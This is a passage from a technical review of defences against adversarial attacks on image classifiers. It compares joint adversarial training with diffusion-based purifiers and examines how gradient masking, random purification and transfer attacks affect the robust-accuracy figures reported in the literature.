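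RAMP, Jiang and Singh's method, is designed to do that. They noticed that an l∞-robust network loses much of its l∞ robustness after a single pass of fine-tuning on l1 attacks. RAMP therefore trains on the two attack types with the largest budgets by volume, which are l∞ and l1 at the usual settings. It uses the worse of the two attacked versions of each image, as in the maximum scheme, and adds a penalty for every image that the network still classifies correctly under the l∞ attack. The penalty pulls the network's output under the l1 attack towards its output under the l∞ attack. RAMP leaves out l2 attacks because a mixture of the other two covers most of what they can do.

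When training from scratch, RAMP also includes a step meant to recover some clean accuracy. After each pass through the data, it compares the weight changes from ordinary training with those from adversarial training, layer by layer. Where they point in similar directions, it mixes part of the ordinary change into the update. On a small network, this step added about 6 seconds to a 78-second pass.

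The table compares RAMP with the maximum scheme and with the quick 2021 fine-tuning method, which randomly picks between l1 and l∞ attacks. The ImageNet budgets are 4/255 in l∞, 2 in l2 and 255 in l1.

| Network and method | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 from scratch, maximum | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 from scratch, RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |
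| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, quick fine-tuning | 89.6% | 54.4% | 76.7% | 58.0% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, RAMP | 90.6% | 54.7% | 74.6% | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet, small transformer, quick fine-tuning | 68.4% | 38.1% | 51.8% | 23.8% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet, small transformer, RAMP | 66.0% | 35.7% | 50.2% | 30.0% | 29.1% |

When networks are trained from scratch, RAMP's gain of 0.6 points over the maximum scheme is no larger than the variation between runs. The rise to 53.3% comes mostly from using a much larger network that had already been adversarially trained with extra data. That figure is still about 20 points below the 73.71% that the best CIFAR-10 network keeps against l∞ attacks alone.

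Union accuracy also varies greatly with the budgets. A ResNet-18 trained with RAMP reached 59.1% when the l∞ budget was 2/255, and 37.1% when the l∞ budget was 8/255 and the l2 budget was 1.5. *S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's framework with a training penalty based on statistics of the network's weights, and reports the best union accuracy so far for that small network at both settings. Joint training has therefore kept improving since RAMP, but no result here suggests that the gap in accuracy between one attack type and three will soon close.

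### Attacks outside the training list

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests ImageNet classifiers on varied attacks they were not trained on, including four new ones. Kang and colleagues found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to these attacks, and that l∞ tests gave a narrow picture of a classifier's robustness.

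One response is to train on a single very broad attack type. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) keeps the usual perturbation budget but measures distance with LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look to a person. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal activations on the two images. Moving a picture one pixel to the left can change thousands of pixel values by large amounts, yet people barely notice. A good perceptual distance would treat that shift as a small change, along with faint noise, slight recolouring and many attacks nobody has thought of yet.

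Perceptual training doesn't require a list of attack types, but its protection is still limited. LPIPS only approximates human perception, and an attacker can look for places where the approximation is poor. Other attacks are easy to see but don't mislead people. For example, a sticker on a road sign is obvious, but drivers can still read the sign. Because the sticker is a large perceptual change, a perceptual budget small enough to preserve an image's meaning would probably exclude it.

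Training on several ordinary attack types also gives some protection against new ones. Jiang and Singh tested CIFAR-10 networks on six attacks the networks had not been trained on, including optimised fog, snow and stripe patterns and an attack that stretches the image. They also measured accuracy on common corruptions such as blur and noise, which are not optimised to fool the network.

| Training | Common corruptions | Six unseen attacks, average | Six unseen attacks, union |
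|---|---|---|---|
| l1 only | 78.2% | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| l2 only | 77.2% | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| l∞ only | 73.4% | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| Maximum of three | 71.0% | 49.6% | 24.4% |
| RAMP | 75.5% | 50.9% | 26.1% |
| A method for common corruptions | 91.1% | 42.7% | 0.0% |

Joint training helps, and the union figure shows this more clearly than the average. But at least one of the six attacks still succeeded on nearly three quarters of images. The gains were also uneven. RAMP was more accurate than l∞ training against snow (40.2% versus 32.9%) but less accurate against fog (40.5% versus 44.7%). The last row shows that accidental damage is not a reliable substitute for attacks. That network was by far the most accurate on common corruptions but had 0.0% accuracy against one of the unseen attacks, which manipulates JPEG compression.

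Even if no list of training attacks can be complete, a company can plan to extend it. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) considers a company that deploys a robust model and later learns of a new attack type, for instance from a published paper. The company then needs to update the model quickly without losing its protection against older attacks. A careless update could easily remove that protection, as the loss of l∞ robustness after one pass of l1 fine-tuning shows.

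With this approach, a new attack will work until the update is ready. A company with twenty classifiers must also update and retest all twenty. An improved purifier could protect all of them at once, if they share the same kind of input. That may be a stronger argument for purifiers than the claim that they never need updating.

### Purifiers under l1 and l2 attacks

Advocates of purification expect a purifier trained only on clean images to protect about equally well against every attack type. The DiffPure results reported in *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) partly support this. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 42.2% accuracy against l∞ attacks, 44.3% against l1, and 60.8% against l2 with a budget of 1, twice the usual size. Its l1 and l∞ results are much closer together than those of Maini and colleagues' l∞-trained network, which kept 50.7% against l∞ and 16.0% against l1.

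Although DiffPure's accuracy is even across attack types, its union accuracy at the standard budgets is at most about 42%, because union accuracy can't exceed the lowest of the individual figures. RAMP's best network reached 53.3%. The classifiers and attacks differed, so the exact gap is uncertain, but these results give no reason to think that DiffPure handles the three standard types better than joint training does.

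Dou and colleagues' own purifier, AMRM-Pure, instead uses the way attacks affect masked autoencoders, which are networks that hide parts of an image and reconstruct them from the visible parts. To reconstruct the missing patches, a masked autoencoder calculates how relevant each visible patch is to each missing one. Dou and colleagues found that an attack too faint to see badly disturbs these relationships and makes the reconstruction much worse. AMRM-Pure therefore adjusts the pixels of the incoming image in small steps that reduce the reconstruction error, within a fixed limit on the total change, and then passes the image to the classifier. One version uses a standard masked autoencoder, and a stronger version uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained with masking.

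The basic purifier needs no attack examples. A "robust" version adds two stages that fine-tune the purifier on images made by attacking it and the classifier together. This is the version in Dou and colleagues' table of "unseen threats", which covers l1 attacks with a budget of 12 and l2 attacks with a budget of 1.

| Purifier | Attacks used in training | CIFAR-10, l1 | CIFAR-10, l2 | CIFAR-100, l1 | CIFAR-100, l2 | SVHN, l1 | SVHN, l2 |
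|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | None | 44.30% | 60.80% | 13.51% | 27.53% | 46.10% | 63.30% |
| ADBM | l∞ | 49.60% | 63.30% | Not given | Not given | 51.20% | 65.70% |
| Robust AMRM-Pure, autoencoder | l∞ | 44.41% | 60.72% | 12.97% | 29.58% | 47.09% | 60.51% |
| Robust AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | l∞ | 65.11% | 73.57% | 41.15% | 43.27% | 55.53% | 70.18% |

DiffPure is the only entry built without attacks. The other rows instead show how well l∞ training carries over to l1 and l2 attacks, which is still useful. It seems to carry over well for the MaskDiT version. Without attack training, the basic version kept 50.57% accuracy against l∞ attacks and 64.53% against l2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on l∞ attacks raised these to 62.13% and 73.57%, so l2 accuracy improved almost as much as l∞ accuracy. Ordinary classifiers trained on l∞ attacks usually transfer less evenly.

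The best row would be a strong result if confirmed. Its lowest CIFAR-10 figure is 62.13%, against l∞, so its union accuracy could in principle be higher than RAMP's. But Dou and colleagues don't report its union accuracy, and it can't be calculated from the separate figures because different attacks may succeed on different images. They tested only 512 images from each dataset. The table also has some inconsistencies. They describe the CIFAR-10 classifier as a WideResNet-70-16, but the 73.57% matches their result for the smaller WideResNet-28-10. Elsewhere, they report 68.55% for the purifier fine-tuned on the smaller network and placed in front of the larger one. DiffPure's l2 accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 27.53% in this table and 31.53% in another.

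### Blur, stickers and distortion

These three attack types all add a limited amount to the pixel values. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested purifiers on attacks that change images in other ways. Its blur attack chooses how to average each pixel with its neighbours, its occlusion attack covers the middle of the image with a small patch, and its distortion attack shifts pixels to nearby positions.

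Any of these can be written as a change added to the image, but the change is usually large. A standard purifier searches for an ordinary image near the one it receives. A search wide enough to cover such large changes may find ordinary images from several classes, with no way to determine which is right. If the purifier searches only nearby, it may return an image that is still blurred or distorted.

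NAPPure also reconstructs what the attacker did. It assumes that the incoming image is f(x, e), where x is the unknown clean image, f is a known kind of change, such as blurring, and e describes the particular change. Starting from the incoming image and no change at all, it adjusts x and e in turn to reduce

‖D(x + noise) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(e) + λ₂ · ‖incoming image − f(x, e)‖².

The first term uses a diffusion model's denoiser, D, and is low when x is an ordinary image. The second discourages drastic changes. The third is low when applying the change e to x reproduces the received image. For a blurred road sign, the search should end with a sharp sign and a description of the blur.

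Nan and colleagues tested the method on road signs from the GTSRB dataset and on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under attack. LM is another diffusion purifier that adjusts an image directly to make it more ordinary. In the adversarial training row, each attack type has its own network, trained on that type.

| Defence | Signs, blur | Signs, patch | Signs, distortion | Signs, l∞ | CIFAR-10, blur | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, distortion | CIFAR-10, l∞ |
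|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 61.7% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 47.9% | 20.1% | 76.4% | 14.3% | 35.4% |
| DiffPure | 61.5% | 46.3% | 21.9% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 69.7% | 23.1% | 79.1% |
| LM | 53.3% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 79.1% | 60.2% | 36.1% | 13.1% | 70.1% |
| NAPPure, told the type | 86.9% | 74.2% | 51.4% | 83.2% | 66.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% | 82.8% |
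| NAPPure, not told the type | 76.2% | 57.2% | 37.4% | 66.4% | 60.5% | 76.4% | 25.4% | 76.6% |

The standard purifiers protect poorly against some types of attack. DiffPure dropped from 79.1% against l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 to 23.1% against distortion, and LM gave road signs no protection from patches. Neither purifier was trained on l∞ attacks, so their bias towards these attacks must come from the way they purify. Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack tests another kind of change that purifiers may handle badly.

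NAPPure's higher scores require the attack type to be specified. Without that information, it has to consider all four types at once, and its average lead over DiffPure shrinks to about 2 points on CIFAR-10. The lead on road signs is still about 12 points, probably because signs depend more on clear edges and shapes. Neither case includes a kind of change missing from NAPPure's list. A defender who left distortion off the list would presumably get little more protection against it than an ordinary purifier provides. Nan and colleagues also chose λ₁ and λ₂ by trying many values on attacked images, and the patch version needs an extra network trained on images with random patches.

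A defence built on a list of possible changes to an image can still be more flexible than one trained on a list of attacks. When Nan and colleagues combined weaker versions of all four attacks on road signs, the version of NAPPure that considers every type kept 54.5% accuracy, while DiffPure kept 30.0%. NAPPure also tolerated changes in patch size, with accuracy of 85.2% for a 5 × 5 patch, 74.2% for 7 × 7 and 68.0% for 9 × 9. Against blur on ImageNet, however, it barely improved on DiffPure, with 21.5% accuracy compared with 20.8%, even when given the attack type.

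The absolute scores are probably too high. Nan and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but their stated objective includes the classifier and not the purifier. DiffPure's 79.1% against l∞ attacks is also far above the 42.2% it kept under Li and colleagues' stronger attack. Since a weak attack can only overstate robustness, the low scores for DiffPure and LM are more trustworthy than the high scores for NAPPure. The comparison with adversarial training is also weak, because the network's 35.4% against l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 is about ten points below what Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017.

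### Built without attacks, but not without assumptions

"Attack-agnostic" is easy to read as a claim about which attacks a defence stops, but what developers trained it on and what it can handle often differ:

| Defence | Attack examples used in training | Changes it is designed to handle |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ adversarial training | l∞ | Small changes to every value |
| Joint training or RAMP | Several types | Any of those types, one at a time |
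| DiffPure | None | Changes that a chosen amount of noise can hide |
| Basic AMRM-Pure | None | Changes that a small correction can undo |
| Robust AMRM-Pure | l∞ | The same, with better results on l1 and l2 |
| NAPPure | None, apart from random patches | Kinds of change that the defender has listed |

Purifiers have an advantage here because a defence limited to one kind of change usually covers more attacks than one limited to a list of attacks. DiffPure's similar results against l1 and l∞ attacks suggest that this holds for small added changes. The advantage doesn't extend to every attack. DiffPure, for example, can't undo colour changes, and its best noise level depends on the attack.

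### A test that could settle the question

The existing results come from different classifiers, budgets and attacks, and most purifier papers leave out union accuracy. RobustBench can't fill the gap because it excludes purifiers that use random noise. A fair test would need one set of attacks, fixed before anyone submits a defence, and would run every attack against the complete system:

1. An outside group publishes some of the attack types, such as the three standard ones and a patch, and keeps others secret.
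2. Each team submits a finished defence for the same classifiers and datasets. The team can't change any settings afterwards, including a purifier's noise level or the weights in NAPPure's formula.
3. The group attacks each whole system with gradients that pass through any purifier, averaged over its random noise. It also runs at least one gradient-free attack of each type, to catch the kind of failure that Tramèr and Boneh found on MNIST.
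4. The group reports clean accuracy, union accuracy on the published types, union accuracy on the secret types, and accuracy against combinations.

Tests of random purifiers should also fix how many attempts an attacker gets, and give every defence the same number, because the chance of a random mistake grows with each run. Suppose a purifier causes a mistake on 5% of runs, whatever the image. If the system runs once on each of eight attacks that have no effect, the chance that it gets all eight right is only 0.95⁸, or 66%. The test should also use more than the usual 512 images, which leave a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with about 1.4 for 5,000 images.

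The most informative result would be the drop in union accuracy from the published attack types to the secret ones. If a purifier's accuracy fell much less than a jointly trained network's and ended up higher, the purifier would have the breadth its advocates describe. The group could then reveal the secret attacks, give every team the same compute to respond, and test all the attacks again. This second round would help a company with twenty classifiers estimate the cost of responding to each new attack.

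## Whether purification withstands attackers who know about it

When Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022, a large CIFAR-10 classifier protected by it was 71.29% accurate under attack. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues attacked the same kind of system within the same l∞ budget of 8/255, and accuracy was 17.19%. Part of the drop comes from more accurate gradients in the attack, which exposed a weakness the defence already had. The rest comes from a stricter rule that counts an attack as successful if any of several tries works. Whether that rule is fair depends on how many tries real attackers get.

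### Misleading gradients

A gradient attack can fail because no allowed change fools the system, or because the gradient doesn't lead to the changes that would. When the gradient is at fault, researchers speak of gradient masking. The system is still easy to fool, but the test gives it a high robust accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three causes:

- The defence includes a step without a usable gradient, or one that causes numerical errors.
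- The defence makes random changes, so the gradient differs from run to run.
- The defence feeds a network's output back into a network many times, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous along the way.

DiffPure draws fresh noise for every image and runs a large network 100 times in a row, so its gradients can be random and unstable. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions the concern that this randomness gives a false sense of robustness.

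The concern comes from past attacks on published defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. They defeated seven by working around misleading gradients.

In an extreme case, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (*Keep It Real*, 2025) put Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images, in front of an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was 78.73% on clean images and 78.84% under a gradient attack on the whole system with a budget of 4/255. The attack did about as badly when the team replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers. When they used gradients from another network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

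In the first results, an attacker who knew nothing about Hyperprior lowered accuracy to 48.76% with images built against the bare classifier. As with Defense-GAN on clothing pictures, the better-informed attacker did worse, leaving accuracy at 78.84%, so that figure had to be wrong.

### Nine defences tested again in 2022

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each input. Most were purifiers, and some adjusted the classifier instead. The robust accuracy originally reported was too high for all nine. The table gives five of the results, for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

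| Defence | Reported | Retested | Classifier without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier using a score-based generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Purifier guided by a self-supervised task | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Purifier taking a single gradient step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Purifier using a collection of extra images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Layer based on differential equations | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

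Four of the nine made an already robust classifier weaker. Their reported scores had looked respectable mainly because the classifier underneath was adversarially trained.

Testing with a standard attack can overstate a defence's robustness, as it did for the differential-equation layer. Its developers ran AutoAttack on the original network and passed the resulting images to the defended one. AutoAttack returns the unaltered image whenever it fails, which it often does on a robust network, so many of the test images carried no attack. In a repeat of this test, the defended network scored 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues made sure that every image carried an attack, it scored 52.2%.

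The score-based purifier did much better than the rest. It lost half of its reported accuracy, but it still raised an undefended classifier's accuracy from 0% to about 34%. It is the method in the study most similar to DiffPure, so these results gave some reason to expect that diffusion purifiers would lose much, but not all, of their reported robustness.

### DiffPure's accuracy from 2022 to 2025

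Nie and colleagues had themselves shown that the choice of gradient matters. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy against BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why BPDA is weak here. Its assumption is roughly right for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change an image, but diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

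For their main results, Nie and colleagues obtained the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients directly through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. Under PGD attacks, accuracy fell from 74.38% with the first method to 46.84% with the second.

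They also found that AutoAttack, the field's standard test, was the weaker attack on this defence. With the better gradients, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy against AutoAttack but only 46.84% against PGD averaged over many random runs. The original evaluation had therefore used both a poor gradient and the weaker attack. GDMP, a purifier that uses the incoming image to steer the denoising, did worse, with its accuracy falling from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

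Later teams found ways to compute the full gradient without running out of memory. The attack in *DiffAttack* is also designed to disrupt the intermediate denoising steps. Li and colleagues used plain PGD with 200 steps, averaging each gradient over 20 runs. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) questioned the practice of judging an attack by a single random purification. The table gives DiffPure's results in these tests on CIFAR-10. The figure for Wang, Fu and colleagues is the one Kassis and colleagues quote.

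| Test | Gradient through the purifier | What counts as a success | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, BPDA | None | One purification fails | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | From a second equation | One purification fails | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | Through a shortened purifier | One purification fails | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | Full | One purification fails | 45.31% |
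| Li and colleagues | Full | One purification fails | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full, with errors corrected | One purification fails | 48.05% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | Approximate | Any of 10 fails | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full, with errors corrected | Any of 10 fails | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full, with errors corrected | Most of 10 fail | 39.45% |

(The tests used two sizes of WideResNet, but where a team tried both, the results differed by less than 2 points.)

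Four teams with different methods arrived at 45% to 48% for a single purification. Li and colleagues doubled the number of random runs, and separately the number of attack steps, and neither change strengthened the attack. DiffPure's real accuracy under this rule is probably close to these figures. That is far better than nothing, since an undefended classifier scores 0%, but well below the 66.60% that an adversarially trained network of the same design already had in 2022. (The 42.2% that Li and colleagues give for DiffPure elsewhere is for a version with five denoising steps.)

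In Li and colleagues' stronger test, the random version kept 45.83% robust accuracy and a version with deterministic denoising kept 41.21%, a gap of less than 5 points. Nie and colleagues had found a 31-point fall without randomness and inferred that randomness itself protects the classifier. Most of that apparent benefit had come from making the attack harder to run, as RobustBench's organisers suspected.

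Gradient-free attacks did not reveal any of this. In the *DiffAttack* tests, DiffPure kept 82.81% accuracy under Square Attack. Such attacks can catch some kinds of gradient masking, but a high score against them is weak evidence that a random purifier is robust.

### One purification or ten

A random purifier can label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose an attacker has made an image that fails on 10% of purifications. If the attacker submits it ten times, the chance of at least one mistake is

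1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

A defence that looks 90% reliable on this image is thus 35% reliable against someone who can try ten times. A majority vote over ten purified copies changes the odds again, because a mistake now requires at least six bad copies:

| Chance that one purification fails | At least one of 10 fails | Six or more of 10 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 0.01% |
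| 30% | 97.2% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63.3% |

Voting nearly eliminates occasional failures, but it doesn't help with an image that fails more often than not. These calculations are for one image. An average failure rate of 10% over many images could also mean that one image in ten always fails and the others never do, in which case extra tries don't help the attacker.

The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the application. Wang, Fu and colleagues had in mind systems such as logins, which block a user after a few attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that a sender of spam or phishing pages can usually try as often as they like. Resubmitting a failed image can succeed only against a random defence. An ordinary adversarially trained classifier gives the same image the same answer every time.

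The 17.19% figure probably understates robustness against an attacker who gets only ten tries. As Kassis and colleagues describe the test, the attack runs for up to 100 steps, checks ten purifications at each step, and stops at the first success, so an image goes through up to 1,000 purifications before it counts as robust. If each purification had a 1% chance of failing, the test would almost certainly record a successful attack, but an attacker who submitted the image ten times would succeed at least once only 9.6% of the time.

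The same selection probably explains why the majority vote's accuracy, 39.45%, is lower than the 48.05% for a single purification, even though voting should help. Another test avoids this problem by purifying only the final image, 20 times, and counting the defence as failed if any of the 20 attempts fails. In that test, DiffPure kept 30.86% accuracy with the smaller WideResNet. The attack ran for only 20 steps, so a longer one might have done better, but about 30% seems a fairer estimate of the defence's accuracy against persistent attackers.

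### Why the denoiser doesn't protect itself

Kassis and colleagues also challenge the theory behind purification. The theory assumes that the denoising network works correctly on attacked inputs, but attackers can fool that network like any other.

Their theorem concerns an attacker who follows the gradient of the purifier and classifier together. The chance of a wrong label is an average over all the random paths that the denoising could take. The proof shows that the gradient of this average passes through the denoising network at every step of every path. The attacker therefore changes the input in a way that makes the purifier more likely to produce images that the classifier gets wrong.

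The theorem describes the goal of such an attack but doesn't establish how often it succeeds. The attack's budget may be too small to change the denoiser's output much, and the 39.45% under majority voting shows that it often is. Still, the argument removes a reason to trust purifiers before testing them.

It also implies that an attacker with accurate gradients should need no special tricks for diffusion models. The experiments mostly support this. Against DiffPure with voting on CIFAR-10, the standard attack and the one from *DiffAttack* both reduced accuracy to 39.45%, and the one from *DiffHammer* reduced it to 38.28%, a difference of three images. On ImageNet, the extra objective in *DiffAttack* made the attack weaker, leaving accuracy at 42.21%, compared with 32.81% under the standard attack.

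Accurate gradients were difficult to get. Kassis and colleagues found problems in earlier code, including too few random runs per gradient and a rounding error that made the two directions of the calculation use slightly different denoising times. The worst case was MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. Earlier software ignored the gradient through that guidance, which was the only way an attacker could influence the output. Restoring the gradient cut MimicDiffusion's accuracy from the reported 92.67% to 25.78% under majority voting, and to 2.73% when one failure among 128 purifications counted as a successful attack.

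These are the main results for two older purifiers, with AutoAttack budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Each system purified an image 10 times on CIFAR-10 and 8 times on ImageNet.

| Dataset, classifier and purifier | Any failure counts | Majority vote | Clean accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure | 17.19% | 39.45% | 91.02% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, GDMP | 7.03% | 16.80% | 92.19% |
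| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure | 12.11% | 29.69% | 77.02% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, DiffPure | 21.09% | 32.81% | 77.34% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, GDMP | 20.70% | 32.83% | 75.00% |

Each figure comes from 256 images and could be off by about 4 to 6 points. Voting also raises clean accuracy by a few points, so an owner who can run the extra purifications has little reason not to use it. But even with voting, DiffPure no longer beats the adversarially trained networks, which kept 39.25% and 35.50% accuracy under attack on the two ImageNet designs in the original DiffPure comparison.

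### Smooth changes that defeat both kinds of defence

Most attacks change each pixel separately, and the purifier's random noise hides many of those changes. Kassis and colleagues therefore tried low-frequency changes, which shift neighbouring pixels together. They limited these changes with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person, rather than with an l∞ budget.

DiffPure failed almost completely, even with majority voting. Its accuracy fell to 0% with all three ImageNet classifiers, and to 2.73% and 3.13% with the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, although the CIFAR-10 systems voted over 128 purified copies. GDMP's accuracy was never above 0.39%, or one image in 256.

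As tested, adversarial training also gave almost no protection against this attack. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained on other kinds of change kept only 0.78% accuracy under smooth changes.

How serious the attack is depends on whether people would notice its changes to the images. Kassis and colleagues set the LPIPS limit at 0.05, which earlier research on watermarks had found to be imperceptible, and added constraints on colour. But the attack optimises images to stay just within that limit, so a test with human viewers would be more convincing than relying on the threshold.

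### TARO and purification by optimisation

One response is to build purifiers that are harder to steer. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, use several noise levels instead of compromising on one. In the simplest version, TARO makes a coarse estimate of the clean image from a very noisy copy and a fine estimate from a less noisy one, then combines the two for each pixel:

target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse).

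If the coarse estimate of a pixel is 118 and the fine one is 122, a γ of 1.5 gives a target of 124. TARO moves the image towards this target, makes new estimates and repeats. Against l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a γ of about 1.5 worked best, with 87.04% robust accuracy, compared with 55.79% at 3.0. l2 attacks required a larger γ or an added penalty for disagreement between the estimates. Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge that the defender has to choose these settings for each threat model. DiffPure has the same difficulty with its noise level.

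A stronger version adds a learned attack model, which judges how much the difference between the incoming and the purified image resembles an attack. These are the CIFAR-10 results for TARO with two noise levels:

| Test | Images | TARO | TARO with the learned attack model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, simplified gradient | Not given | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| AutoAttack, full gradient | 128 | 71.09% | 87.50% |
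| Low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues | 64, in three trials | Not given | 90.10% |

The last row is the most direct reply to Kassis and colleagues, because a version of DiffPure scored 0% in the same test. But the test used 64 images, so the margin of error could be about 7 points either way. The attack model also learned from generated adversarial examples, so this version depends on the attacks used in training, which Wesego and Rooshenas themselves criticise in earlier purifiers of this kind. The low-frequency result therefore doesn't show that a purifier built only from clean images can resist smooth changes.

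The other scores are hard to accept without independent tests. TARO's 87.50% would put it almost 14 points above the best adversarially trained network and close to the 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people. Lee and Kim found PGD much stronger than AutoAttack against random purifiers, but Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO against PGD with only a simplified gradient and used the full gradient only with AutoAttack. In their tests, an older purifier, Score-Opt, scored 64.96% against PGD and 74.22% against AutoAttack, which suggests that AutoAttack was the weaker attack on at least one defence of this type. The obvious next test would be PGD with the full gradient and a few hundred steps.

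Wesego and Rooshenas checked for one kind of gradient masking. TARO treats its target as fixed while it adjusts the image, which could block part of the attacker's gradient. Removing this feature lowered robust accuracy by less than 2 points.

### Realistic compression

Compression is an older form of purification, and most compression models fail under adaptive attack. At 4/255 on ImageNet, JPEG left a ResNet-50 with 5.19% accuracy. But Räber and colleagues found that some learned compression models that reconstruct realistic images are noticeably harder to attack. Such a model discards the exact texture of a tree's leaves, for example, and generates a plausible new one. The generated detail keeps the image similar to those the classifier was trained on, and may also mask what remains of the attack.

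To isolate the effect, they used CRDR, a compression model with adjustable realism, and ran progressively longer PGD attacks on the whole system. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| CRDR setting | No attack | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.14% | 16.24% | 9.38% | 8.24% | 7.68% |
| High realism | 62.02% | 36.10% | 23.30% | 20.84% | 19.22% |

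Part of the realistic version's advantage comes from better accuracy on clean images, but it also kept a larger share of that accuracy after 400 steps (31%, compared with 17% for the less realistic version). CRDR is deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image again.

Räber and colleagues argue that realism provides actual robustness rather than merely masking gradients. Attacks on CRDR usually worked best with the true gradient, and greater realism didn't make the loss change more erratically from one image to the next. But at both realism settings the loss varied about six times as much as it did for the classifier alone, so some masking remains.

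A stronger attack could lower the 19.22% further, and it is already only about half of what the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the DiffPure comparison kept at the same budget. When Räber and colleagues combined the two approaches by putting CRDR in front of the top 11 RobustBench models, accuracy fell for every model. Realistic compression looks more useful for a classifier that nobody can retrain than for one that is already robust.

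### Attackers who have only a similar purifier

Advocates of purification can also object that most attackers don't have the purifier's gradients. In Li and colleagues' tests on photographs of house numbers, DiffPure averaged 92.20% accuracy against three attacks that only query the system and one built on the undefended classifier. The best adversarially trained network averaged 81.38%. Purifiers would be the better choice if these were the only attackers to worry about.

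The study by Wang, Zheng and colleagues weakens this argument considerably. Their attacker has never seen or queried the target's purifier, but knows that one exists and builds the attack on a public substitute. The substitute was a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps in front of a ResNet-50. They then tested 500 attacked images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, on systems that paired the same ResNet-50 with eight other purifiers, including blurring, JPEG and several diffusion models.

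| Target's purifier | Success of an attack built on the bare classifier | Success of an attack built on the substitute purifier |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The average success rate was 80.4%, or 79.5% excluding the test on a system with no purifier. A small part of this comes from the purifiers' own errors, since they caused mistakes on 2% to 13% of unaltered images. The choice of substitute also matters, as attacks built on a simple blurring filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

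Keeping the purifier secret, or switching randomly between several, would therefore add little protection if purifiers all have similar weaknesses. Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers use a random process hidden from attackers, but this may also be difficult. The process would have to differ from public purifiers in the weaknesses it leaves, not only in its details.

### One purifier in front of many classifiers

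A company that puts one purifier in front of twenty classifiers saves on training, but it may give attackers a single point of failure. Wang, Zheng and colleagues changed the purifier and kept the classifier fixed, whereas the company would use the same purifier with different classifiers, so their results apply to its situation only indirectly.

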